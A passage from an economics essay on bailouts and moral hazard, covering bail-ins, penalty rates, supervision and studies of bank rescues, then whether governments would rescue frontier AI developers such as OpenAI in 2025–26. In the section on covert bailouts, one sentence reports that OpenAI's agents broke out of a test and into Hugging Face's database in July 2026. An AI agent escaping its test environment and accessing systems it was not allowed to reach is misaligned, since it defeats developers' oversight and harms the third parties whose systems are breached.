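### Taking from owners and creditors

Wiping out or diluting the shareholders weakens both the insurance effect and the strategic effect, because a larger rescue is worth little to owners who will not share in it. In the example with two kinds of regulator, if a rescue took half of the owners' shares, a 24% chance of a reluctant regulator, rather than 38%, would be enough to keep the bank on the safe plan.

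To set the terms, the government has to know what the firm is worth without help. If it overestimates this, the owners gain from the rescue. If it asks for too much, they may refuse and hold out for a better offer, especially when everyone knows that *c* is very large. Bernardo and colleagues suggest that the government could have the power to force a firm to accept.

They also advise the government against keeping a stake to earn a return. Suppose it took 10 from any later success in the example above. It would collect 1.75 on average, but new owners would expect less and the manager would work less, so the subsidy needed to restart the project would rise by about 1.9. They recommend selling the shares to private owners at once and recovering the cost from healthy firms. This advice depends on their assumption that private owners would run the firm better.

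Taking the shares does not stop lenders from offering cheap credit to a firm they expect the government to save, so some of the losses have to fall on creditors. Regulators call this a bail-in. It requires a list of who has lent what, and a judgement about which lenders can bear a loss without failing themselves. It can go wrong in two ways:

- **Creditors charge more in advance.** Pandolfi, in *Bail-in vs. Bailout*, finds that a full bail-in is the best response once a bank has failed, but that expecting one raises the bank's cost of debt and gives bankers less reason to monitor their loans. If moral hazard is severe, lending can collapse unless the government commits to something milder.
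- **Regulators avoid using it.** White and Walther show that a tough bail-in can reveal bad news that only the regulator knew, and so alarm other creditors. A regulator with wide discretion will therefore be too gentle. They favour rules that require a tough bail-in after bad news that everyone can see.

Governments may also exempt creditors they favour. In the 2009 rescue of Chrysler, secured lenders recovered about 29 cents on the dollar, while a benefit trust for union members received 55% of the new company. Bernardo and colleagues count the unions among those who made significant concessions, but Casey and Posner stress how well the trust did. They argue that a union protected from losses if its employer fails has little reason to accept painful changes that might prevent the failure.

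### Charging a penalty rate

Bagehot advised central banks to lend freely in a panic, but only to sound borrowers and at a high interest rate. The high rate makes rescue less attractive, which weakens the insurance effect. To lend only to sound borrowers, the lender must judge whether they can repay, which is hardest in a crisis.

The charge falls most heavily on the firms most likely to survive, which are the wrong ones to penalize. If a loan carries a penalty of 20, a firm with a 90% chance of surviving to repay it expects to pay 18, and a firm with a 30% chance expects to pay 6. A firm nearly certain to fail hardly cares about the penalty. Once a firm has borrowed, the penalty also makes survival less valuable, so the firm has less reason to take care.

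Sound banks may avoid emergency loans. Casey and Posner report that central banks have generally ignored Bagehot's advice to charge high rates because they fear that banks will borrow too late or not at all. In 2007–08, banks avoided the Federal Reserve's ordinary emergency loans, which carried a stigma, and found less visible sources of public support.

Casey and Posner argue that moral hazard is "partly self-correcting and largely exaggerated". A bank will avoid needing help if accepting it damages its reputation, and crises are so rare that the prospect of emergency loans can hardly affect its behaviour. Casey and Posner acknowledge that the reputation argument is weaker when banks can borrow in secret. The rarity argument does not apply to a firm so large that its own failure would cause a crisis, and they accept that moral hazard is more severe for such a firm.

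### Inspecting before a crisis

Inspection requires the government to be able to see a firm's precautions, and on its own it can do harm through the strategic effect. It weakens that effect only if the government responds to what it finds with something other than a larger rescue, such as the threshold for help described earlier or an order to hold more capital. The order is easier to enforce than the threshold because a government can discipline a healthy firm without risking the harm that the firm's failure would cause.

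Early inspection also avoids the risk of punishing the wrong firms. Casey and Posner argue that officials cannot tell during a panic which firms managed their cash badly.

Even a well-enforced requirement can discourage other precautions. Santos and Suarez find that requiring banks to hold liquid assets makes bankers more careful at banks whose failure would probably endanger the financial system, but less careful at other banks. A government therefore needs to know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

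A rescuer must also decide whether to publish what it finds. In Shapiro and Skeie's model, regulators publish informative stress tests, which examine how banks would cope with a crisis, only when depositors are already pessimistic, because publication then saves them from having to support sound banks. In better times, a reluctant regulator prefers to conceal the weak banks. The market therefore gets the information late, when owners can no longer do much about their risks.

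Concealing information about banks may still be the better choice during a panic. *The Value of Opacity in a Banking Crisis*, a 2020 post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports evidence that suppressing balance-sheet information helped in a crisis. In *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2015), disclosure helps lenders tell good banks from bad ones but can cause runs on the bad ones, so the right amount depends partly on whether the government can afford to support those banks.

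### Preparing for an orderly failure

A procedure for orderly failure differs from the other conditions because it makes a rescue less necessary rather than less pleasant. The authorities take over the failing firm, keep its essential services running, and sell or close the rest, which lowers *c*. In the Samaritan example, reducing *c* from 100 to below 20 would end the expectation of help, and so remove both the insurance effect and the strategic effect. Reducing *c* only to 22 would be a poor result, because the government would then rescue only a careless firm.

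To use the procedure, the authorities have to notice the failure early and know who depends on the firm. Casey and Posner doubt that anyone can predict which links between firms will matter in the next crisis. If officials lose confidence in the plan at the last moment, they will rescue the firm, and firms that expect this will not be deterred from taking risks.

Bankruptcy can also become a rescue in practice. General Motors and Chrysler went through bankruptcy in 2009, but the government financed it and largely decided who would be paid. Bidders for either company had to accept those payments, so no one learned whether a private buyer would have offered different terms.

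### Rules for the rescuer

Casey and Posner call it a paradox that a government wants both to commit itself never to rescue firms and to be able to rescue them when necessary. In response, they propose presumptions rather than a ban, and officials would have to overcome those presumptions with evidence.

| | Ordinary times | System-wide credit crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent financial firm that cannot borrow | Strongly against rescue | In favour |
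| Insolvent financial firm | Strongly against | Neither way, but shareholders may be penalised |
| Non-financial firm | Strongly against | In favour only if it is solvent and cannot borrow |

They could not think of any event in American history that would have justified a rescue in ordinary times. Non-financial firms face a stricter test because their failure rarely spreads through the credit system.

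Other principles limit how the government uses its power. In a crisis it may be the only lender, so it should charge somewhat more than a normal market rate rather than the most that desperate firms would pay. It should not favour firms with political connections or discriminate against foreign ones. Agencies should usually make the decisions because they act faster than Congress, and they should hold hearings when there is time. Courts should not be able to block a lawful rescue, but people the government has treated unfairly might later sue it for damages.

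A rescuer applying these rules needs the most information when it is hardest to get. All three presumptions for a crisis depend on whether a firm is solvent, and Casey and Posner admit that this is sometimes unclear. Confining rescues to system-wide crises also gives firms a reason to take risks that would make them fail together, as in the models of Acharya and Yorulmazer and of Farhi and Tirole. Casey and Posner rely on crises being rare, but their frequency depends partly on the risks that firms choose to share.

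Congress could still set the rules aside in an emergency. Casey and Posner reply that Congress may be slow to repeal a law, and that even principles with no legal force would help the press and the public judge a rescue as it happened. The rules would then work through the government's reputation. They would deter a firm only if it believed that the political damage to officials from breaking them would outweigh the harm from letting the firm fail.

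## What studies of actual rescues found

Comparing rescued firms with others shows little about moral hazard, because weak firms are the ones that need rescuing and they would look riskier even if they had never expected help. The comparison also misses firms that took risks because they expected a rescue but never needed one. The most useful studies therefore use events that changed a firm's chance of rescue without changing its condition, such as an election, a lawsuit or a regulator's decision on an application.

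Nearly all of these studies concern banks, and most test the models' simplest prediction, that a firm takes less care when it expects help. In theory, a guarantee may also make a bank more careful, because it lets the bank borrow cheaply, which raises its future profits and gives it more to lose. Economists call the value of those future profits the bank's charter value.

### German banks that expected help

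*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) studies German banks from 1995 to 2006. When a bank was in danger of failing, its banking association's insurance fund could inject capital, so the money did not come directly from taxpayers. If the fund did not inject capital, the bank disappeared in a merger.

Dam and Koetter first estimated how a troubled bank's chance of receiving capital depended on its finances and on regional factors, such as elections and how often the state's banks had received help before. They used the result to estimate the chance of rescue for every bank, including sound ones, and then checked whether banks with a higher chance of rescue were more likely to get into trouble.

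When the expected chance of rescue rose by two standard deviations, the probability of distress rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. A bank counts as distressed if it would have failed without help. This definition matters because rescue money can lower the failure rate even when firms are taking less care. An earlier version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), covered 3,517 banks and found an increase from 6.2% to 9.9% when the expected chance of rescue rose from about 38% to 89%.

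The method assumes that the regional facts affect a bank's risk only through its chance of rescue. This is plausible for elections. *The political economy of bank bailouts* finds that German savings banks were equally likely to get into trouble throughout the electoral cycle, but that local politicians were 30% less likely to put money into a troubled bank in the year before an election. The assumption is weaker for past rescues. Banks in a state with many past rescues may do badly for other reasons, and controls for unemployment, growth and bankruptcies may not capture all of these.

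The 2011 version provides slight evidence of the strategic effect, which requires a rescuer that treats weaker firms more generously. Among troubled banks, those with more bad loans and smaller hidden reserves were more likely to receive capital. But this does not show that any bank let itself weaken to get help. Dam and Koetter also assume that the regulator cannot see a bank's risk when the bank chooses it, so their main estimate is closer to a test of the insurance effect.

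The study also tested whether supervisors could reduce the problem. Warnings made no difference. Action against managers, such as rejecting an appointment or limiting a manager's responsibilities, lowered the probability of distress by 0.62 percentage points on average, and fines lowered it by 0.45 points, though less reliably. With other measures of risk, fines still reduced risk in most cases, but action against managers did not. These results only modestly support the idea that a rescuer should penalise managers.

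*The political economy of bank bailouts* found that savings banks rescued by local politicians restructured less and performed considerably worse than those supported by a state-level association. This fits Buchanan's argument for keeping helpers at a distance from the people they help.

### Taking a guarantee away

German savings banks had a government guarantee until a lawsuit over European subsidy rules led to its removal, which the authorities announced in July 2001 and completed in 2005. Financial trouble at the banks did not cause the removal, so studying it avoids much of the selection problem.

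Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) found in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* that the savings banks responded by cutting off their riskiest borrowers. The earlier *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (2010) gives figures for the business customers of 452 savings banks between 1996 and 2006. After the announcement, the average borrower's score for financial health rose by 7.5%, the average loan shrank by 17.2%, and borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest even though they were safer. Savings banks that had lent to riskier customers beforehand changed the most, but they might have moved back towards the average anyway.

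The 2010 version also compares the savings banks with 877 German banks that never had the guarantee. The bond figures cover a smaller group of banks in the 12 weeks before and after the announcement.

| | Savings banks, before | Savings banks, after | Other banks, before | Other banks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of return on assets | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| Capital as a share of assets | 4.3% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
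| Extra yield on bonds, percentage points | 0.45 | 0.51 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

Bondholders began to charge savings banks slightly more, and the banks relied more on insured deposits and less on lenders who would react to risk. This fits the argument that lenders stop caring what a firm does when they expect a government to repay them. But about two thirds of the relative change in volatility comes from the other banks becoming more volatile, and Germany's 2002–03 recession may have hurt those banks more than the savings banks.

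Another study of the same reform, *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, finds the opposite, that savings banks took more risk after losing the guarantee. It attributes their higher borrowing costs to the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that they partly own, which had also lost the guarantee and passed on their own higher costs. The savings banks' charter values fell, so they had less to protect. It therefore remains uncertain which effect of the reform was stronger.

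### American banks after 2008

Regulators turned down some applicants to the US Treasury's capital programme of October 2008, which lets researchers compare approved applicants with rejected ones. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, found that banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities after receiving support.

The details come from a 2012 version, *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, which covers 521 listed institutions. Of these, 416 applied for government aid, regulators approved 329, and 278 accepted the money. The sample leaves out 17 of the largest institutions, partly because regulators appear to have asked them to join, but including them gives similar results.

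The study compares approved banks with similar banks that regulators rejected. Compared with rejected banks, approved banks raised their acceptance rate by 4.9 percentage points for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6% relative to rejected banks, yet their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%. Most of the extra risk came from replacing safer assets with riskier ones of the same broad type. Capital ratios do not show this change, so a government relying on them would have thought the banks had become safer.

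Bayazitova and Shivdasani (2012) find that strong banks opted out of the programme, and Duchin and Sosyura note that regulators rejected weak ones, so the approved banks were neither the strongest nor the weakest. Regulators might still have approved banks that were about to become riskier for reasons unrelated to the rescue. To address this, Duchin and Sosyura matched banks by financial condition and also predicted approval from a bank's local connections to members of the House finance committees. The second method works only if the connections did not affect risk in ways other than through approval, such as by making a bank expect lenient supervision.

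The 51 banks that won approval but did not take the money provide the most informative comparison. Their risk-taking rose about as much as that of the banks that took it, so the likely cause is what approval suggested about future help, not the capital or its conditions. The increase was larger at bigger banks and mostly involved assets exposed to the whole economy. Models of herding predict this if governments are more willing to help when many banks fail together.

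The figures overstate how much riskier the approved banks became, though, because they measure the difference between approved and rejected banks. The share of riskier mortgages rose at approved banks and fell at rejected ones, perhaps because the rejected banks concluded that they could not count on help.

Duchin and Sosyura cite research by Berger and colleagues, which found that German banks generally took less risk after receiving compulsory capital support, except during crises. This support went to the weakest 7% of banks and signalled that regulators would watch them closely, whereas approval for support in America signalled that the government stood behind the bank. The German result is compatible with Dam and Koetter's, because a bank may take risks while it expects a rescue and become cautious after it has needed one.

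Evidence from other countries is broader but isolates causes less well. *Bailouts And Moral Hazard*, a discussion paper, covers 781 banks in 90 countries. Banks that seemed more likely to get government support had more debt and riskier assets, and so did banks whose competitors seemed likely to get it. Letting Lehman Brothers fail reduced the effect only briefly, perhaps because so many rescues followed. Esade's *Risky business* describes research by Del Viva and colleagues covering 1980 to 2014, in which the shares of rescued banks came to resemble lottery tickets, with a small chance of a large gain.

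These methods are hard to apply to carmakers because the American government rescued only two in 2009, too few to compare with similar firms that it turned away.

### The price of not being seen to borrow

If accepting help makes a firm look weak, firms should be willing to pay to avoid it. The Federal Reserve lends to sound banks at a posted rate through its discount window, and in December 2007 it also began auctioning loans to many banks at once. Both required the same collateral, and the window's terms were at least as good. Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011) used the auctions to measure this stigma in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, revised in 2015.

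Every winner in an auction paid the lowest successful bid. If the window charged 2.5%, a bank that bid 3% might win and pay 2.9%. If it bid just under 2.5%, it would either win and pay less than 2.5% or lose and borrow from the window at 2.5%. So a bank that did not mind using the window would have no reason to bid above the window's rate.

In 21 auctions with 185 banks, 56% of bids were above the discount window's rate. These bids exceeded the rate by 0.44 percentage points on average, and by 1.43 points just after Lehman failed. Banks may have been willing to pay even more than they bid to avoid the stigma of borrowing from the window. Mistakes probably don't explain the high bids, because half of the banks that ever bid above the rate did so in at least two thirds of the auctions they entered.

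Scott, in *Statement on Stigma and the Discount Window*, objects that banks may pay more than the window's rate for reasons other than stigma, such as to avoid posting collateral. This is a good objection to estimates based on the federal funds market, where banks lend to each other without collateral. It is a weak objection to the auction results, because banks had to post the same collateral at the auctions as at the window. Hu and Zhang (2025) likewise try to explain why banks avoided the window but used the auctions, although both had the same borrowing requirements.

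The premium supports the assumption behind models in which firms refuse help to look strong. It does not show whether stigma offsets moral hazard by making firms more careful before they need help.

Stigma might even discourage banks from preparing to borrow from the discount window. Armantier and Holt (2024), in *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, note that before Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had pledged little collateral at the window and had not tested its access for more than a year. Depositors then withdrew $42 billion in one day. Signature Bank, which failed the same month, had pledged no collateral and not run a test for more than five years. Stigma could explain this lack of preparation, but so could poor management or confidence that someone would help.

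### Laboratory experiments

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the experimenter decides who can expect help. But the stakes are small, and most participants do not run firms.

In Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's experiment, *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, participants whose group would bear part of their losses took more risk than those who bore their own, but much less than theory predicted, as if they felt responsible for what they cost the group. This restraint weakened as they repeated the game. In *Does a Deposit Insurance Scheme Induce Moral Hazard among Bankers?*, Sahadewo used real bankers as participants and found that generous deposit insurance led those running smaller banks to choose a larger share of risky projects. Deposit insurance has a similar effect on incentives to a rescue, though it is not a rescue as defined here.

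Other experiments tested ways to remove stigma. In *Overcoming Discount Window Stigma* (2020), participants playing banks decided whether to borrow from a central bank, and others playing investors decided whether to fund them. Making the loans cheaper or harder to detect did not prevent stigma, but requiring banks to borrow at random times did, because borrowing then revealed less about a bank's condition.

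The same remedy worked less well once stigma had formed. In the 2024 experiment, participants played 15 rounds under rules that made borrowing look bad, then 15 under rules meant to remove the stigma. With random borrowing, no more than half of the banks chose to borrow in the last three rounds, compared with more than three quarters when there had been no earlier stigma. Even when loans were free and borrowing was the best choice whatever anyone else did, fewer than 70% borrowed. In a later version, Armantier and Holt attribute this to inertia and find that adding a new lending facility can help, as the Federal Reserve's auctions seem to have done. A government may therefore find it easier to prevent stigma in a new programme than to remove it from an old one.

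### When supervisors see less

Few studies vary what a rescuer can observe. The closest is *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), a study of American savings-and-loan institutions, or thrifts.

In 1983 the regional body that supervised thrifts in Texas, Arkansas and three other states moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas for better transport links, not because of the condition of the thrifts. Most of its supervisory staff resigned instead of moving. According to the 2018 version, this left two field supervisors to cover almost 500 thrifts, and normal supervision did not return for about two years.

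Thrifts in the affected district increased their risky property investments by about 7% of total assets compared with thrifts elsewhere under the same federal rules. They also grew faster, used accounting tricks to inflate their capital, and were more likely to fail later. Similar commercial banks in the same states had a different supervisor and did not show this pattern. The 2017 version adds that the extra risk-taking stopped after examiners and supervisors arrived from other parts of the country.

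This only appears to contradict the prediction that a firm takes less care when its rescuer can see its precautions, because that prediction applies to a rescuer who responds to carelessness with a larger rescue. Supervisors could instead demand changes while a thrift was still open, so their departure removed control as well as information. The insurer also owed depositors their money regardless of what supervisors had seen, so a thrift could not get its depositors a larger payment by looking careless.

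With fewer supervisors, insolvent thrifts also stayed open longer and cost the insurer more when they failed. This supports the models in which firms gamble when they can hide losses, which makes the eventual rescue more expensive.

Other evidence points the same way but has the same limitation:

- **Distance.** Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) found that banks took on more debt after their supervisor closed a local office, especially if the closure meant a longer drive between them. Supervisors who are farther away learn less that is not in the accounts, but they may also find it more expensive to intervene.
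- **Attention.** *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held safer loans, without growing more slowly or earning less.
- **Monitoring by a rescuer.** In December 2003 the fund that supports German savings banks announced that it would monitor their risk, charge riskier banks more and intervene more readily. Their borrowers became safer still from 2004, but Gropp and colleagues cannot rule out a late response to losing the guarantee.

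A cleaner test would give the rescuer better information about some firms without giving it any more power over them. *Empathic Responsiveness* did something similar with individuals, varying what donors knew about whether welfare recipients wanted to work. Among donors with strongly humanitarian and egalitarian values, the median offer was $5 to a recipient who seemed industrious and $1 to one who seemed lazy. These donors gave less to people who seemed to make less effort, which is the reverse of what the strategic effect requires. But unlike a government when *c* is large, the donors faced no harm to third parties if they refused, and the experiment did not test whether recipients would have worked harder if they had known donors were watching.

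## Whether frontier AI developers are expected to be rescued

Dam and Koetter could estimate a German bank's chance of rescue because many German banks had already needed rescue. Their method doesn't work for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, because no government has yet had to decide whether to rescue one. Researchers have to infer lenders' expectations from officials' statements, governments' dealings with AI companies and the price of insuring AI debt.

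### What the White House and OpenAI said in 2025

Friar made her remark about a "backstop" on 5 November 2025. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, quotes this denial and agrees, arguing that a technology company is mostly a group of talented people who can work elsewhere. Unnamed officials then said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

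Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that if the company had bet wrongly, the market would deal with it and the government should not. He had told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort, but explained that he meant for catastrophes caused by AI, not for surplus data centres. A government could pay for the damage from a catastrophe and still let the developer's lenders lose their money.

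Other statements from those weeks were less reassuring to taxpayers. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that OpenAI had asked the White House in a letter for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity. Later in November, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth, that a reversal would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats this as an early hint of a request for help.

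Sacks's statements are consistent, because the failure of one developer may do little harm while the failure of the whole industry does a great deal. An official who believed both would refuse to help a developer that failed alone but might help several that failed together, which is the condition for collective moral hazard.

A developer can also benefit from the expectation of a rescue that never comes. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual bailout, because partners commit money more readily and politicians hesitate to withdraw their support. He thinks Friar's remark hurt the company because it forced the administration to deny a possibility that was more useful to OpenAI when left vague. The owners in the example of the safe and risky plans likewise benefited before any rescue.

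### A public stake in OpenAI

In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that he wanted talks on a public stake in OpenAI to move forward. OpenAI's Sam Altman had reportedly first raised the idea in 2025. OpenAI would give shares to a fund that would pay American citizens, though nobody had yet set any terms. By early July the stake under discussion was 5%, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The PYMNTS article also reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had held no such talks. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute a similar share, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026).

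This would not be a rescue, because OpenAI was not failing and the government would receive the shares without putting money into the company. At a valuation of more than $850 billion, a 5% stake would be worth over $42 billion.

A government stake could still make a rescue more likely. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who helped design the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, worries that a stake implies the government will help if things go badly. Harikrishnan (2025), in *OpenAI’s Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*, quotes him as wanting no government money in the industry. Suppose a rescue would cost 10, prevent 8 of harm to other people and keep alive a company worth 100 that would otherwise be worth nothing. A government without shares would refuse. If it owned 5% of the shares, a rescue would also save the 5 they were worth, so it would pay. If citizens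 received a yearly payment from the fund, they too could lose money if the government refused.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give the government a much larger stake. It would take half the shares of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and give the government votes and board seats. In the example, that half stake would add 50 to the government's gain from a rescue instead of 5, but the board seats would give the government some say over the risks that could make a rescue necessary.

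OpenAI's case is part of a wider policy. The federal government holds stakes in 41 private businesses, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). The best known is its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. It acquired this in August 2025 by converting $8.9 billion of promised but unpaid funding into shares. In late November 2026, Trump said of taking a stake in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, "maybe I should do it". He had not discussed a stake with the company by 1 December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, objected that Nvidia did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

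### Refusing in advance

Bessent has been the administration's main voice on the subject and has mostly denied that there is a problem. In September 2026 he said that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies, which had to take responsibility for themselves and could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). On 21 October he dismissed the idea of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). A week later he said that the Treasury was monitoring AI financing but saw no problem in it. According to Dong (2026, *贝森特“安抚华尔街”*, in Chinese), his reason was that the specialised companies renting out AI computing power were only a small part of the industry.

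A government that believed this would have no reason to rescue anybody. But officials try to sound calm whatever they believe, as Paulson did when he called nine banks healthy. Bessent had earlier been worried enough to suggest that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones, to avoid disturbing the market for government debt. Patterson and Mallaby discuss this suggestion in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* Companies that followed it would have to refinance sooner, which would leave them more exposed to a panic.

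House Democrats have tried to rule out rescues in advance. On 28 October 2026 *The American Prospect* revealed a seven-page draft resolution led by Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. It calls on Congress to refuse extra money or exceptional regulatory help to any company or financial institution facing collapse because of stress in the AI market, and to support the people harmed instead. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* describes the measure as nonbinding and not yet introduced. Casar wanted an early vote in the next Congress if Democrats won control.

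The resolution is no more binding than the preamble to the Dodd-Frank Act. Its offer to support the people harmed is more useful than its refusal to rescue firms. If laid-off workers and other victims could count on help, a developer's failure would hurt them less, and refusing to rescue it would be easier. The part about financial institutions is the hardest to believe, because it would rule out emergency help for a sound bank caught in an AI panic, the kind of rescue Casey and Posner think most justified.

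Opposition to a rescue comes from both the left and the right. In November, the watchdog Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, makes a conservative case against a rescue and complains that Republicans are leading the drift towards one. In early December 2026, officials had promised no developer a rescue, and a vote for one would have been unpopular in both parties. A government facing an actual failure could still decide to intervene.

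### Forms a rescue could take

Help for a developer need not look like the bank rescues of 2008. It could take any of six forms, which benefit different people.

| Form | Who gains most | Nearest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees | Lenders | OpenAI's request in 2025 |
| Buying shares | Creditors; existing owners give up part of the company | Intel |
| Government contracts | Owners, who give up nothing | Ordinary purchases of AI services |
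| Limits on liability | Owners and lenders, at the expense of anyone the company harms | White House request on cyber incidents, November 2026 |
| Forced merger | Creditors and customers | Savings-and-loan takeovers in the 1980s |
| Nationalisation | Users, and lenders if the state takes on the debts | None for an AI developer |

A forced merger might cost no public money, but it would leave a larger survivor and fewer developers to replace the next one that fails. It might also be unnecessary, because a rival could hire the failing developer's staff instead. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, almost all of the company's employees said they would leave for Microsoft, which could have acquired most of what made OpenAI valuable without buying it.

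Critics argue that a rescue has already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. The measures they count as bailouts include a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026, which would speed the building of data centres. They also include a move by the Securities and Exchange Commission to exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements, and a White House request of 12 November that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents.

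Leicht's counterargument, written a year earlier, is that supporting an industry differs from rescuing a company. Permits and tax credits help every developer, whereas a guarantee for OpenAI would give it an advantage over its competitors. He complains that after Friar's remark, critics mistook even sensible proposals, such as a wider tax credit for the AI supply chain, for bailouts. Casey and Posner's definition of a rescue supports his distinction.

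For moral hazard, though, it matters more whether a company must be in trouble to get the help. A faster permit helps only a company that survives to use it, so it raises *y*, the value of survival in Baris's notation, and gives the company slightly more reason to be careful. Relief given because AI shares are falling works like a rescue. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer point out that the concessions sped up in November as investors left AI stocks, but the industry had wanted many of them long before.

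The other two measures have less to do with timing. A limit on liability weakens precaution even in a company that never comes near failure, because the company pays for less of the harm it does. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the database of the AI company Hugging Face. Bessent called that the responsibility of OpenAI's management, but Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer expect that the White House's request would protect developers from paying damages in such cases. And if lighter rules let banks and funds buy more of the riskier data-centre debt, a failure would hurt more of them, and a later government would find it harder to refuse a rescue.

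### How much harm would a failure do?

Whether a refusal is believable depends on the external cost of failure, *c*. Furman thinks this cost is small for AI companies. He said in December 2025 that they are "not banks" and are not too big to fail. The housing crash was devastating because banks, insurers and money-market funds all held mortgage securities that they believed to be safe. He thinks the end of the dot-com boom is a better comparison, and it brought only a shallow recession. Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labour questions, but his argument is unlikely to help the company obtain a rescue.

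Leicht adds that much of the money in AI has been promised for data centres and chips but not yet spent. Another company could use the data centres that already exist, so they would keep more of their value than a closed car factory does. OpenAI also employs few people, so a government would gain less politically from saving it than from saving the carmakers in 2009.

The case for a large *c* starts with debt. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a January letter warning Bessent that AI companies were turning from their own profits to "complex and opaque debt markets" for funding. AI companies also finance one another. A chipmaker may invest in a developer, which borrows more and promises to spend the money on computing power that uses the chipmaker's products. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer, and lenders to the data centres may lose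 money too. According to Horowitz, the International Monetary Fund counted 14 such deals in October 2026. They involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, linked to $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. He also cites Nvidia's disclosure that it could owe up to $118 billion on guarantees.

These sums measure how closely the companies depend on one another, and only part of the money would be lost in a failure. In April the IMF judged that a slowdown in AI investment would, for the time being, have a "modest" effect on financial stability. Investors have since become more nervous. In a Bank of America survey that Patterson and Mallaby cite, almost 40% of fund managers named spending by the largest AI and cloud companies as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

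The comparison with the dot-com crash may also understate the danger. The Open Markets Institute calculates that in March 2026 the eight most valuable American technology companies made up 36% of the S&P 500 share index, compared with 15% for the top eight at the dot-com peak. All American shares were worth more than twice the country's annual output. The institute still opposes a rescue, arguing that the collapse of technology companies would not spread as a banking collapse does, and that governments have better ways to deal with the consequences.

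Its two positions are compatible, because a rescuer cares less about the total damage from a crash than about the part a rescue would prevent. Rescuing one developer would not restore investors' confidence in AI, so most of the fall in share prices would happen anyway. A rescue might prevent unpaid bills to data centres and losses for their lenders, but a government could instead help financially sound lenders directly.

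The national security argument for a rescue is the hardest to quantify. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, thinks public money would naturally follow if politicians believe that winning an AI race with China is a matter of survival. The government set a precedent in 1971, when it rescued Lockheed because the armed forces needed it. Leicht doubts that the argument would still persuade people after a crash, since they would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue forecasts. He also distinguishes the need for AI from the need for OpenAI, although he finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without harming the rest of the industry.

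Whether a rescue is expected probably depends on whether one developer fails or all of them do. If one fell behind and its customers moved to a rival, the harm to others would be modest, as Sacks said. But if lenders stopped financing all the developers at once, there might be no healthy rival to take over.

### Nationalising what the market rejects

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose rescuing the laboratories but not their investors. If the companies failed financially, the government would turn their research into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run their computing centres like public utilities. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers' pay would fall to civil-service levels.

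Owners who expected this would gain nothing from failing, so the insurance effect on them would largely disappear. The proposal does not specify what lenders would receive. If the government took on the companies' debts to keep the computing centres running, the effect on borrowing would be the same as under a guarantee. Lower pay might also drive away the staff, who are much of what the government would be trying to keep.

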